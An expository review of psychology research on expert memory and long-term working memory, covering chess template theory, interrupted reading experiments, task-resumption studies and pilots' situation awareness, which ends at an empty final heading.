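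Recall also depends on the order in which players see the pieces. Ericsson and Kintsch claimed that experts can store scrambled items independently, as the waiter JC did with his orders. But Charness, and also Frey and Adesman, presented chess positions piece by piece and found that players remembered more when the pieces came in meaningful groups than column by column or at random.

Recall of several boards shown in a row raises another difficulty. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, showed players up to five positions for five seconds each. With every extra board the players recalled a smaller share of the pieces, but their total was higher than chunking theory allowed. Longer gaps between the boards helped. One master then practised for 150 sessions with a mnemonic technique for telling the boards apart. At his best he reproduced nine boards with more than 70% accuracy,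 about 160 pieces, though Gobet puts his plateau at around eight boards. If players have only one mental board, it can hold only the last position, so links to patterns and schemas would have to preserve the others. LT-WM theory does not explain why untrained players start to struggle at four or five boards.

Gobet considers a second reading of the theory that avoids most of these problems. On this reading, masters attach whole patterns and schemas to the higher levels of the hierarchy, rather than single pieces to squares. Random positions are then hard because they contain few patterns, and masters take in real ones quickly because they recognize patterns quickly. But recognition then explains all of these results, and a few labels in ordinary short-term memory would serve as well as the mental board.

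### Template theory and an opening position

Gobet and Simon's answer is template theory, a revision of chunking theory. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots for the details that vary. Each slot can hold a piece, a small chunk, or an idea such as a plan. Slots may also have default values, which stand in for details the player has not had time to check. Players develop templates for the kinds of position they have studied or played a great deal.

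Suppose a master glimpses a position from the Panov attack, an opening in which White often ends up with a pawn on d4 and no pawns on the columns beside it. (The letter gives the column, counted from White's left, and the number gives the row, counted from White's side.) White's pieces get room for an attack on the king, and Black tries to block the lone pawn and counter-attack in the centre. The template might have a core of 12 pieces: White's king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, the pawn on d4, knights on c3 and f3, and on the other side Black's king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7, with another pawn on e6. This division into core and slots is an illustration, and the slots could look like this:

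| Slot | What varies from game to game | What the master sees now |
|---|---|---|
| The square d5, in front of White's lone pawn | a black knight, a black bishop or nothing | a black knight |
| White's light-squared bishop | on d3, c4 or b3 | on d3 |
| Black's light-squared bishop | on c8, b7 or d7 | on c8 |
| White's pawn on the left edge | on a2 or a3 | on a2 |
| The square e1 | a white rook or nothing | a white rook |
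| White's plan | attack the king or push the d-pawn | attack the king |

The master recognises the template's core almost at once and fills each slot in about a quarter of a second, whereas storing the same details as new chunks would take eight seconds per chunk. In little more than a second he has 17 of the position's 28 pieces. The other 11 stand on common squares, and one chunk of four white pieces and one of seven black pieces would cover them. The template and two chunks make three items, which is about what template theory allows for visual short-term memory.

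Gobet and Simon's program, CHREST, makes slots from experience. If it has learned many positions that agree on most squares but differ on d5, it turns d5 into a slot. Templates therefore help only with familiar kinds of position. SF chose his grouping before a row of digits began, but a chess player can store a position in a template only after recognising something on the board, which almost never happens when the board is random.

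The theory also explains why players can recall only about four or five boards. A player needs one template for each board, short-term memory holds about three, and there is time to store only a little more in long-term memory. The trained master recalled more boards with his mnemonic technique, but like SF and DD, he had set out to improve his memory.

*A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* extends the account to planning, where seven labels had seemed too few. Templates let a player store a line of play quickly and think from one type of position to the next without going through every move. But Delaney describes experiments from 2008 in which the templates that came to mind first kept chess masters stuck on their initial view of a position. Endsley's account of situation awareness predicts the same kind of mistake when an expert matches a scene to the wrong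 schema.

Template theory has gaps as well. In 1998 Gobet suggested that a template stays active for a while after a player recognises it, which would explain why Charness's players remembered so much after 30 seconds. CHREST did not yet include this, so it could not fully explain the result that had undermined chunking theory. *The mind's eye in blindfold chess* identifies another gap. The experimenters showed games move by move on a board that also held irrelevant pieces, which disturbed masters only when they changed during the game. The theory did not specify how players filter out irrelevant pieces.

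### Ericsson and Kintsch reject the slots

Ericsson and Kintsch replied to Gobet in the same journal in 2000. Their title attributes "generic retrieval structures with slots" to Gobet's own 1993 model, and the program he described that year in *A computer model of chess memory* did have a retrieval structure. In template theory, as Delaney explains, the expert has a knowledge structure with slots to fill, whereas in LT-WM theory the expert has learned to tie new material quickly to cues. Cues are reused, so they pick out the right memory only in combination with other cues, such as how recent the memory is.

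This changes what we should expect when masters recall random positions. A slot either holds its piece or does not, but an association can be weak or compete with others tied to the same cue. When Saariluoma dictated four random positions in a row, masters recalled only around 10% of each, against 60% when there was just one, as we would expect if the four positions competed for the same 64 cues. With four real positions, masters recalled around 60% of each, presumably because each had its own meaning, which distinguished it from the others.

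The reply is weaker on speed. Associating a piece with a cue also takes time, and Ericsson and Kintsch give no figure for how long. Their own wording in 1995 supports Gobet's square-by-square reading, since they wrote that chess experts with a mental board could "store each piece at a time at the appropriate location". Their theory can still explain fast recall if masters associate whole patterns with the cues, but then the patterns again provide most of the explanation.

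### The constraint account

In 1998, Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang distinguished tasks in which remembering is the job itself, such as repeating digits, from artificial memory tests, such as rebuilding a chess position that a player would normally have in front of him. They argued that theories of memory processes do not explain experts' recall well in the artificial tests. Under their constraint attunement hypothesis, experts can have a larger advantage the more the material obeys constraints that matter for their goals, provided that they have learned to notice those constraints.

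In chess the constraints include the rules and both players' aim of winning. A real game satisfies both, a random legal game satisfies only the rules, and a game of random moves that may break the rules satisfies neither. Saariluoma's masters did best on real games and somewhat worse on random legal games once these became long. On the third kind they lost almost their whole lead over weak players. The hypothesis fits this order well and requires no assumption about chunks or cues.

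Vicente and Wang's constraint hypothesis implies that experts should lose their advantage on random positions, but a small advantage persists. The theories of chunks and templates predict this, because random placement sometimes produces a familiar pair or trio of pieces, and players who know more patterns will recognise more of them. Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, tested the two accounts on 36 players of widely differing strength, using positions randomised in several ways. The results agreed with template theory and not with the constraint hypothesis. The advantage is about three pieces, so the hypothesis still describes the general pattern well. It does not explain what happens in a player's memory, and Vicente and Wang did not intend it to.

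Ericsson, Vimla Patel and Kintsch answered Vicente and Wang in 2000. They argued that experts recall well because they have adapted to the demands of typical tasks in their field, so even an artificial test draws on skills acquired for real work. A chess player has to imagine future positions to choose a move, so he needs to store positions, and a recall test measures part of that ability. On this view, constraints matter because experts have learned to exploit them, and a theory still has to explain how.

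### Doctors who recall less than students

In medicine, skill and recall do not always rise together. In several studies, people of intermediate training recalled more of a patient's case than experts did, and beginners recalled less than either group. Ericsson and Kintsch argue that experts select what matters and remember the case in more abstract terms. Gobet lists other explanations: experts may spend less time on the text because they reach a diagnosis sooner, or they may be used to having the patient's file at hand and have learned not to burden their memory.

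Gobet considers the finding a problem for LT-WM. Ericsson and Kintsch had suggested that the theory's memory skills help doctors weigh one diagnosis against another. Gobet argues that this requires concrete details, which often decide between two diseases, so experts should recall more of them than intermediates. His argument depends on which details the tests counted, since an expert could remember those that decide the case and still recall fewer in total than an intermediate. Age also complicates the comparison, because recall declines with age and the experts are older than the intermediates in almost every such study.

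Ericsson and Kintsch also took doctors' ability to regroup scrambled facts about a patient as evidence of a retrieval structure. But Coughlin and Patel found in 1987 that scrambling the symptoms harmed experts' recall when the diagnosis depended on the order in which the symptoms had appeared. Doctors seem to store cases by their meaning, as chess players do positions, and scrambling can destroy part of that meaning.

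A training study that Delaney cites shows the opposite case, good recall without skill. In 50 hours, Ericsson and Harris taught a woman with no chess experience to memorise positions. What she stored helped her put pieces back on their squares but not play. A high score on a recall test therefore does not show that someone can use what they remember.

### Recent work on patterns and knowledge

Later research has asked how much of chess memory rests on familiar patterns and how much on understanding. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is (still) power* describes a 2017 study by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who gave 79 players a recall test, a chess knowledge test and a questionnaire about experience. Players who knew more about openings and strategy recalled positions better, even when Lane and Chang controlled for experience.

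Their example is the "bad bishop", a bishop blocked by its own side's pawns because they stand on squares of the colour it moves on. Two positions with a bad bishop may have no group of pieces in common, so a program that learns only patterns of pieces, as CHREST does, cannot group them. The correlation does not show how knowledge helps, and people who know more strategy may also have studied more positions than they reported. Still, the result supports a role for general schemas, which both LT-WM theory and template theory allow for.

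Even beginners recall real chess positions better than random ones. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment with 51 university students who had between 6 and 24 months of basic training. They saw 40 positions for five seconds each, half of them real, and placed more pieces correctly on the real ones. Recall of real positions was the best predictor of playing strength and accounted for 35% of the differences between students. Adding scores from a visual working memory test did not significantly improve the prediction. The researchers estimated playing strength from only ten chess puzzles, so the 35% is rough.

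*In Search of Templates* (Gobet and Jackson, 2001) compared the computer model CHREST with two people who knew virtually nothing about chess and practised memorising positions over 15 sessions. CHREST reproduced the general course of their learning, but it learned more slowly and formed smaller chunks than their largest ones. These differences show where the program needs to change.

Brain imaging has so far done little to separate the theories. Alessandro Guida, Gobet and two colleagues proposed in 2012 that practice first reduces brain activity, as learners acquire chunks, and later shifts it towards areas that serve long-term memory, as they acquire larger structures. Delaney notes that such papers list LT-WM and templates side by side without trying to distinguish them. In 2018 Guida and others suggested that something like a template also helps ordinary readers, who arrange new items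 in working memory along a line in the direction they learned to read.

### Settled and open points

The two sides now agree on several points. Masters who see a position for a few seconds recall it far better than weaker players if it comes from a real game, but only slightly better if it is random. They forget little of a real position during half a minute of other work. Gobet criticizes Ericsson and Kintsch's theory but accepts its general message that experts store information in long-term memory faster than earlier theories supposed. Delaney thinks few researchers today would call long-term memory slow and unreliable for meaningful, coherent material. Both theories keep Chase and Simon's idea that experts learn large numbers of patterns.

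Researchers don't yet know how chess masters add the details of a new game so quickly to patterns they have known for years. Masters may fill slots in a template, or they may use a practised skill to form new associations between the details and cues. In 2018 Delaney called for a computer model of LT-WM so that researchers could compare its predictions with those of template theory. He acknowledged that experts might need both mechanisms, or that a new theory might replace both theories.

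## Readers interrupted in mid-text

Charness's chess players could spend half a minute on other work and still rebuild a position, but few people play chess at that level. Most educated adults have read almost daily since childhood, so reading is a good test of whether people other than specialists use LT-WM. Ericsson and Kintsch count reading among the skilled activities that depend on LT-WM. If they are right, a reader interrupted in the middle of a text should still remember its content on returning. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma tested this in four experiments with 108 university students in Finland.

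### The reading task

Each text consisted of a heading and 11 sentences of eight to eleven words, on subjects such as Finnish swamps, the world's oil resources or the French Revolution. The experimenters chose subjects that students would know a little about from school and the news, since LT-WM depends on what a person already knows. A computer showed one line at a time and controlled the pace. After the sixth line, the reader spent 30 seconds judging whether equations such as 8 × 8 = 64 were correct, then read the other six lines. For comparison, the same reader also read texts without a break.

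After each text the reader answered 12 questions of the form "Was it claimed in the text ...?" with yes, no or don't know. Half of the questions paraphrased claims from the text, and the other half contained plausible claims about the same subject that were not in the text. The experimenters used paraphrases because, according to LT-WM theory, only the meaning of a text lasts, while people soon forget its exact wording. The "don't know" answers let them count omissions, where the reader no longer knew whether a claim was in the text, separately from false recognitions, where the reader accepted a claim that was not in it. Each reader got three texts in each of the two conditions, so the best possible score per condition was 36 correct answers.

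### What the rival accounts predict

According to LT-WM theory, even a demanding break should not impair reading, as long as the sentences came slowly enough for the reader to store their meaning.

In the tag account, which Gobet and Simon favour, an interrupted reader gets back to the text through a small pointer, or tag, in short-term memory. The tag takes up one chunk, however long the text. If arithmetic leaves her no time to refresh the tag, she should lose it and answer "don't know" more often.

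In the decay account there is no tag, and a reader can easily retrieve the text only while it is active in long-term memory. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) describes the best-known version of this account, a theory of goals that Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton published in 2002. In this theory, the most active goal at any moment directs what a person does, and goals that the person has used recently or often are more active. A suspended goal loses activation, quickly at first and then more slowly, unless the person rehearses it. The less active a goal is, the longer it takes to retrieve.

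Oulasvirta and Saariluoma extended this to reading. After 30 seconds of arithmetic, the content of the text should stand out less from the reader's other knowledge of swamps or oil, so the reader should make more omissions and more false recognitions. The researchers admit that they could not set exact values for such a model in their task, so the decay account predicts a loss but not its size.

### Three experiments without a loss, and one with

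In the first experiment each line stayed on the screen for six seconds, and a new equation appeared every three seconds during the break. The break had no measurable effect on any kind of answer. Three seconds per equation might have left readers time to refresh a tag, so in the second experiment half of them worked through the equations as fast as they could. These readers got at least 17 right in half of the breaks, while readers at the fixed pace were shown only 10, and they remembered the text just as well.

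These faster readers took about a second longer over their first equation than the readers at the fixed pace, and then sped up sharply. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma think the extra second was too short for going over the text, because people rehearse too slowly to get through six lines, or even a summary of them, in that time.

The third experiment was meant to leave readers with such poor memory of the text that they would have a reason to rehearse. For each text, readers were told either to judge whether they could picture what each sentence described, to repeat each sentence silently, or to check whether each sentence contained exactly two p's. A break interrupted every text, with either easy equations every five seconds or hard ones every two. The difficulty of the break made no difference under any of the instructions. The letter task was supposed to leave the weakest memory, but the paper's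 results section ranks silent repetition lowest, while its discussion ranks the letter task lowest.

In the fourth experiment, each line appeared for only 2.5 seconds. Five people had tried several speeds beforehand and found two seconds too difficult and stressful. Readers gave about 1.5 fewer correct answers out of 36 when interrupted. Omissions rose by about as much, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance, and false recognitions did not change.

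| Experiment | Readers | Time per line | Conditions compared | Correct answers out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 6 seconds | break / no break | 23.1 / 23.6 |
| 2, fixed pace | 12 | 6 seconds | break / no break | 29.4 / 27.8 |
| 2, own pace | 12 | 6 seconds | break / no break | 27.2 / 27.0 |
| 3 | 36 | 6 seconds | hard break / easy break | 18.7 / 18.3 |
| 4 | 24 | 2.5 seconds | break / no break | 17.5 / 19.0 |

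These averages come from the paper's appendix. In its main analysis, the difference in the first experiment is exactly zero. The first and fourth experiments used the same texts, so their scores can be compared, and the faster pace lowered scores about three times as much as the break did. Readers without a break scored 23.6 at six seconds a line and 19.0 at 2.5 seconds.

### Where the data separate the accounts

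The tag account fits the second and third experiments worst. It predicts more omissions when the arithmetic is harder or faster, but omissions did not increase. However, one tag for one text is very little to keep in memory, and the experimenters did not measure whether the arithmetic prevented people from refreshing it. They relied on an earlier study that found the same task disturbs other work done at the same time.

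The test also makes it hard to detect a lost tag. A question about Finnish swamps gives a strong hint to a reader who has forgotten which text he was reading. His answer shows whether the content is in his memory, but not whether he could have found it without the hint.

The main evidence against the decay account is that false recognitions stayed the same even at the fast pace. The experimenters chose false statements that would be easy to accept, so readers whose memory of the text had blended into general knowledge should have accepted more of them. But the theory of goals mainly predicts how long people need to resume what they were doing, which the experimenters did not time.

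In the fourth experiment, interrupted readers lost 1.25 correct answers out of 18 on the second half of the text, which they read after the break, and 0.29 on the first half. Only the larger loss was statistically significant. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma consider it decisive that the loss fell on the second half, because on the tag and decay accounts an interruption should mainly harm memory of what the person read before it. They interpret LT-WM theory to mean that readers at this pace store as much of the first half as they can, whether or not a break follows. On this interpretation, the break makes it hard to recall the first half quickly enough to connect the second half to it.

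They made this comparison after seeing the overall result, and they never tested the two losses against each other. If the two losses were uncorrelated across readers, the gap between them would be only about 1.2 times its standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in such a figure. Their explanation is also narrower than the one they gave when introducing the experiment. There they wrote that an abrupt interruption might also wipe out whatever the reader was still processing, which would cause a loss for the text before the break. A simpler explanation would also fit the result. At 2.5 seconds a line, a reader still thinking about multiplication may miss the first line or two after the break.

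### How much the null results can carry

Three of the four experiments found no effect, and a study can fail to find an effect because it is too small to detect one. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma therefore calculated statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. For the size they took the loss in the fourth experiment. On that assumption the first two experiments each had a 67% chance of detecting the loss and the third had 82%, so the chance that at least one of them would detect it was

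1 − (0.33 × 0.33 × 0.18) = 0.98.

The borrowed effect size is a problem because it comes from the condition in which LT-WM theory predicts that interruptions do the most harm. The experiments had less chance of detecting a smaller loss at the slower pace. The third experiment also compared hard breaks with easy ones, so it could not have detected a loss that both kinds of break caused.

The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough check. Readers in the first experiment differed so much that the average for the 24 of them could be off by about 1.5 answers in either direction, so that experiment alone can't rule out a loss as large as the one in the fourth. But the 48 readers in the first two experiments together scored on average 0.4 answers higher after a break, and a true loss of more than about three quarters of an answer out of 36 is unlikely. So at six seconds a line,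 a break probably lowered scores little or not at all.

It is less certain that the slower pace made the difference. The first and fourth experiments used the same texts and procedure, and the break lowered readers' scores by 0 and 1.5 answers. These drops differ by about 1.5 standard errors, which is not significant by the usual test. Adding the second experiment makes the difference just significant, but its readers had different texts. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma never varied the pace within a single experiment, which would have tested its effect directly.

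The experiments had no novices either. LT-WM is a theory of skill, and the experimenters assumed that all their students were skilled readers because they had been reading for at least ten years. A comparison with weak readers, or with texts on unfamiliar subjects, could have shown whether skill protects people from the effects of interruption. Without one, the results also fit the much older idea that people remember what they have had time to understand.

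### Interruptions on the same subject

The experimenters chose arithmetic because it was unrelated to the texts. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma's 2004 study, *Long-term working memory and interrupting messages in human–computer interaction*, had interrupted people with other texts. Students watched a speaker on video and repeated his words aloud, at about 100 words a minute. Then they either repeated a different text from another speaker for 30 seconds or looked at a blank screen. Afterwards they told the experimenter everything they remembered of the first text, and their recall was scored out of 12 points.

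Twelve students averaged 4.74 points after the blank screen and 4.00 after the interrupting text. After the interrupting text, they also added more information that was in neither text, such as facts they already knew about the subject. The experimenters take this to mean that the interruption cut short the linking of the text to existing knowledge, making the two harder to tell apart.

This loss in free recall occurred at 100 words a minute, about the same pace as in the slow condition of 2006, in which readers lost nothing. Several things could explain the difference. Free recall gives no hints, whereas a yes-or-no question does. Students with a blank screen could also spend the half minute going over the text, while the comparison texts in 2006 had no pause. And repeating one text after another involves more similar tasks than reading and doing arithmetic.

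Another experiment from 2004 tested the tag account. Students heard four texts, each followed by a break, and learned only at the end which one they had to recall. They scored 3.97 points when other texts filled the breaks and 4.34 when the screen stayed blank. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma argue that four tags would have overloaded short-term memory and caused a much greater loss. But each text needs only one tag, and people can hold about four chunks, so the tag account could still be right. The numbers are also doubtful, because the paper reports twelve participants but its statistics imply sixteen.

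The last of these experiments, with 18 students, varied the subject of the interrupting text. The students recalled an average of 3.74 of 12 points after a text on an unrelated subject, but only 3.04 after one that continued the main text. After a text that covered some of the same material as the main one, they recalled 3.25, which was not reliably different from 3.74.

The students sometimes mixed up the texts. One main text described how heat affects outdoor workers, and its continuation mentioned people who said they felt fine and then fainted. A student who had to recall only the main text also reported the fainting. The students may have stored both texts well, but a cue such as "heat at work" led to both, and they could not always tell which one a fact came from. Such an interruption can therefore cause errors in recall even after a person has stored the material.

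### When each step leads to the next

Edwards and Gronlund (1998), in *Task Interruption and its Effects on Memory*, found a way to prevent this kind of confusion. They gave 128 students a map of a small town with 19 places, such as a bank and a post office. The students memorised a list of ten items and then fetched them one by one by typing commands. They did this six times with the same items. One group fetched them in the same order every time, and the other in a new random order.

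Halfway through the sixth round, the students got a message that the first phase was over, and they worked on something else for three minutes. Some added up rows of numbers. Others planned the most efficient route for collecting 15 other items from the same town, a task much like the one they had left. The experimenters then asked the students where they had been when the computer beeped and what they were going to fetch next.

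After the similar interruption, students who had seen the items in changing orders named the next item correctly no more often than chance, and they remembered their last location less well than students who had done the sums. Among students who always had the same order, the similar interruption did no more harm than the sums. In two further experiments with changing orders, students unscrambled anagrams of the items during the interruption. Their memory for the task again suffered, in one experiment even for locations, which were not in the anagrams.

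Edwards and Gronlund attribute the difference to the links between items. In a fixed order, each item becomes a cue for the next, so a person who remembers one part can recover the rest. They compare this to a less developed form of LT-WM, since their students had practised for less than an hour, while Ericsson and Kintsch write about years of practice.

A simpler explanation is that after five rounds with the same list, students knew its order and only had to remember where they had stopped. Whichever explanation is right, the students needed a stable order much more than expertise. A coherent text offers something similar because one statement leads to another, which may be part of why the readers with six seconds a line coped so well.

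The experiment can't show how much harm the interruption did overall, because every student was interrupted. The question about what to fetch next also tests memory for an intention, which the reading experiments did not measure.

### How long people take to get going again

A person can remember everything and still need time to work out where he was. In the reading experiments a computer set the pace, so readers could not pause to reorient themselves, and the experimenters could not see whether they needed to. Most experiments on how quickly people resume a task have them act on a screen. They usually measure the resumption lag, the time from the end of the interruption to the first action in the main task.

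Monk and colleagues had students program a simulated video recorder with a mouse. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared and the students had to follow a moving aeroplane with the mouse instead. When the recorder came back, they took about 1.5 seconds to make the next click, compared with 0.9 seconds between clicks when nothing interrupted them. Longer breaks slowed them more. The fitted lag rose from about 1.2 seconds after a three-second break to 1.8 seconds after a 58-second break. The curve began to flatten somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds, as the theory of goals predicts if a goal's activation falls fast and then slowly. Most of this decay would have happened by the end of the 30-second breaks in the reading experiments.

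Harder interruptions also slowed the students' return to the task. In a further experiment they took 1.3 seconds on average to resume after a blank screen, 1.6 after tracking the aeroplane, and 1.8 after comparing letters that a computer voice read out. Harder arithmetic did no harm in the reading experiments, but there people had to remember the meaning of sentences, whereas Monk and colleagues timed how fast people remembered which button came next. The findings can both be right if rehearsal helps people remember the next step in a procedure but adds little to their memory of a text they have understood.

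Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, looked beyond the first action after an interruption. In their study, 375 students played a computer game in which they sent tanks against enemy positions and had to weigh fuel against ammunition, clicking about once per second. They played three blocks of 20 minutes. About 12 times per block, a simulated radar screen replaced the game for 30 to 45 seconds, and the students had to classify the symbols on it. Then the game reappeared exactly as they had left it. There were 13,377 interruptions in total.

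The first click after an interruption took about four seconds, and later clicks became gradually faster until about the tenth, some 15 seconds after the return. In total, an interruption added four to five seconds, much more than the resumption lag alone would show.

Altmann and Trafton explain the curve by supposing that a player rebuilds the mental context of the game piece by piece. The context includes goals, plans and earlier results, and these are linked to each other. Each piece that the player retrieves makes the next one easier to retrieve. In their model, the time for response number p is

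time = F × e^(−A), where A = a + a² + … + a^(p−1).

F is the time for the first response, for which A is zero, and a is the strength of the link between neighbouring pieces. If F is 4 seconds and a is 0.5, the first four responses take 4.0, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.7 seconds. The help from earlier pieces adds up, but each further piece adds less, so the times level off at about 1.5 seconds.

With practice the students became faster overall, and the shape of the curve changed. F fell from 4.3 seconds in the first block to 3.8 in the third, and a rose from 0.46 to 0.50 after the first block and stayed there. Altmann and Trafton infer that the links became stronger as the players settled on particular ways of playing. They present this as an addition to LT-WM theory, which holds that experts store their work in linked form but does not specify the order in which they retrieve it. The decay account and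 LT-WM theory are thus less opposed here than in the reading experiments. In Altmann and Trafton's theory of goals, activation determines how quickly a person can retrieve something, and links in long-term memory are one source of activation.

The researchers discuss another possible explanation for the curve. People who recall the same item several times in a row get faster each time, so the players might simply have been warming up to a single goal. The researchers prefer their own model because it explains the change with practice, but the data do not rule out the warm-up. The players were beginners with an hour of play, so the experiment does not show how fast an expert recovers. It also does not show whether the players remembered their plans correctly, because the game offered no clear definition of an error.

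Their figure of 15 seconds may also explain the loss in the fast reading condition. At 2.5 seconds a line, the six lines after the break lasted exactly 15 seconds. If readers recover as gradually as players do, they would have spent the whole second half of the text getting back into it, while at six seconds a line they would have had 36 seconds. The loss would then affect the text after the break, even if the first half was safe in memory. This is a conjecture, since clicking on tanks and reading about oil are different tasks.

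People can recover a little faster if they prepare for the interruption. In *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people solving simple puzzles. Those who had a brief chance to prepare resumed faster, and changes to the screen afterwards slowed them down. Altmann and Trafton gave some of their players four extra seconds of warning, which saved only about one second on the first response. In an earlier experiment that Oulasvirta and Saariluoma cite, eight seconds of preparation cut the resumption lag from eight seconds to four, but the advantage almost disappeared with some practice.

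### People with more and less working memory

If experts get around the limits of short-term memory, then a person's short-term memory capacity should matter little in tasks they have mastered. The comprehension studies that Delaney describes are evidence against this, since long interruptions harmed readers with low working-memory capacity. *Interventions to reduce the negative consequences of interruptions on task performance* (Zhang, Kawashima and Shinohara, 2023) cites two later studies of other tasks, both from 2016, in which people with a higher capacity resumed a task faster and more accurately.

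Their own first experiment tested whether the advantage lasts beyond the first action. Students clicked 26 letter buttons, scattered at random over the screen, in alphabetical order. Somewhere between I and S, the screen changed to a Japanese story, and for two minutes the students had to delete certain characters from it while following the plot. When the buttons returned, nothing showed how far the students had got. The 13 students with higher capacity returned to their earlier level of performance faster than the 13 with lower capacity.

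In a second experiment, the students with higher capacity made fewer errors after the interruption. Zhang and colleagues also found that a suitable interval between an alert and the interruption reduced errors in both groups.

LT-WM theory can accommodate these results, because the task gives a person almost nothing to link together. Whether they stopped at K or at M is an arbitrary fact that changes with each trial. The six conditions for LT-WM include meaningful material and a way to organise it, and a single letter offers neither. The results do show that skill with the material is not enough, since these students had known the alphabet for years. The question remains open for text, because Oulasvirta and Saariluoma did not measure their readers' capacity, and an average loss of zero could hide a loss among the lower-capacity half.

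The evidence suggests that readers who have had enough time to take in a passage's meaning before a break will probably still recognise that meaning half a minute later, however absorbing the break was, unless it involved similar material. Six seconds a sentence was enough for these students, but 2.5 seconds probably was not.

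## Pilots reading a cockpit

Oulasvirta and Saariluoma's experiments did not settle whether skill can make up for a small working-memory capacity. The psychologists Young Woo Sohn and Stephanie Doane took up this question in 2003. They measured capacity and LT-WM skill separately in 50 pilots and calculated how well each predicted the pilots' situation awareness.

Many psychologists think that people differ inherently in a general capacity for keeping information active, and that this capacity matters in any demanding task. Ericsson and Kintsch attribute the differences to practice. They argue that even the usual tests of capacity partly measure skill, since a test built on reading sentences favours practised readers. If they are right, a pilot's capacity should matter less as their LT-WM skill grows.

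### Two cockpits and half a minute of counting

Sohn and Doane recruited 25 student pilots, who had flown 60 hours on average, and 25 flight instructors, who had flown 907. To measure LT-WM skill, they adapted the chess experiments. A computer showed two consecutive snapshots of a cockpit for 40 seconds. The pilot then counted backwards aloud by threes for 30 seconds, as fast as possible, to clear his short-term memory. After that he filled in the blank instruments of one of the two cockpits on paper, and he did not know beforehand which one it would be.

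The eight readings were airspeed, heading, altitude, pitch (whether the nose points up or down), bank (how far the wings tilt), engine power, rate of climb and rate of turn. An exact answer earned full marks. For pitch, bank, climb and turn, the right direction with the wrong value earned partial marks.

Six pairs of snapshots showed routine flight. Three pairs showed states that no pilot would ever meet, such as (to invent an example) an aircraft turning steadily left with its wings tilted to the right. These did the work of random chess positions. An experienced pilot should have nothing in long-term memory that fits them, so Sohn and Doane took the difference between a pilot's two scores as the measure of LT-WM skill:

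instructors: 0.65 − 0.37 = 0.28

students: 0.56 − 0.35 = 0.21

If all eight readings count equally, the instructors got about 5.2 right for a real cockpit and the students 4.5. For an impossible cockpit, both groups got about three. The pattern matches the chess results, although the instructors' lead is much smaller than a chess master's.

The pilots also had much more time. They had 40 seconds for two cockpits of eight readings each, or 2.5 seconds per reading, while a chess master has 0.2 seconds per piece. Even at the older chess theory's eight seconds per chunk, the pilots had time to store five chunks. The test therefore shows that pilots remember much of a cockpit through half a minute of counting, but it cannot show that they store it unusually fast.

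### Judging where the aircraft is heading

The capacity test, which was unrelated to flying, showed pilots tilted letters, some of them mirrored, one at a time for 2.2 seconds each. The pilots said whether each letter was normal or mirrored while remembering the tilts in order. In another version, they remembered the letters instead of the tilts. Each set had two to five letters.

In the situation awareness task, the pilot read a goal such as "Altitude 3,500 ft, Heading 180°, Airspeed 90 kt" above a cockpit snapshot, which stayed on the screen for 20 seconds. A second snapshot, from about five seconds later in the same flight, then replaced it. The pilot judged whether the aircraft would reach the goal within another five seconds if nobody touched the controls. In 27 of the 50 trials, one reading in the second snapshot ruled this out. The task requires all three of Endsley's levels of situation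 awareness, since the pilot has to read the instruments, combine the readings and project what the aircraft will do next.

| Average per group | Students | Instructors |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of real cockpits | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Recall of impossible cockpits | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| LT-WM skill score | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Capacity, tilts in order | 3.03 | 3.50 |
| Capacity, letters in order | 3.49 | 3.68 |
| Accuracy of judgement (d′) | 1.24 | 1.55 |
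| Seconds to a correct judgement | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The accuracy score, d′, measures how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, regardless of any bias toward one answer. For a pilot with no such bias, a score of 1.24 corresponds to about 73% correct and 1.55 to about 78%, where guessing would give 50%.

The instructors judged more accurately but not reliably faster. Their half-second lead is small compared with the differences within each group, and the data are compatible with a true lead of two seconds or a lag of one. The recall test also had no time limit. The experiment therefore supports a claim about accuracy, but not the claim that LT-WM lets experts grasp a situation quickly.

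### Capacity and skill together

Sohn and Doane next calculated how much of the variance in accuracy between pilots each measure explained. LT-WM skill, entered first, explained 15%. Capacity explained another 9%, and the interaction between the two another 7%. Together they explained 31%, leaving most of the variance unexplained.

In such a calculation, the measure entered first is credited with any variance that both measures explain. Skill and capacity were weakly correlated, at 0.20. From that correlation, one can calculate that capacity would have explained about 14% of the variance if entered first, and skill a further 10%, so neither is clearly more important.

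An interaction means that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. In this case, extra capacity helped pilots with low LT-WM skill a good deal and pilots with high skill hardly at all. The published coefficients give a rough idea of the size. They imply that one more unit of capacity, on the researchers' standardised scale, raised the accuracy score by

- 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38 for a pilot one standard deviation below average in LT-WM skill,
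- 0.19 for a pilot of average skill, and
- 0.19 − 0.19 = 0 for a pilot one standard deviation above average.

The instructors led the students by 0.31, so for a pilot with little LT-WM skill, one unit of capacity made a bigger difference than being an instructor rather than a student, as LT-WM theory predicts.

The evidence for the interaction is weak, however. Chance alone would produce one at least this large about 4% of the time, just under the usual threshold of 5%. When Sohn and Doane analysed the two groups separately, capacity predicted accuracy among students, explaining 17% of the variance, and LT-WM skill predicted it among instructors, explaining 29%. But they found no significant difference between the groups in this respect when they tested for one. The separate analyses therefore do not establish that beginners rely on capacity and experts on skill, and Sohn and Doane themselves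 advise caution.

They also conclude that capacity and LT-WM skill are separate, because the two hardly correlated and instructors had no more capacity than students. With 50 pilots, though, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from slightly below zero to about 0.45. The instructors did remember about half a tilt more than the students, and a study of this size would miss a true difference that small more often than not.

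### What the skill score measures

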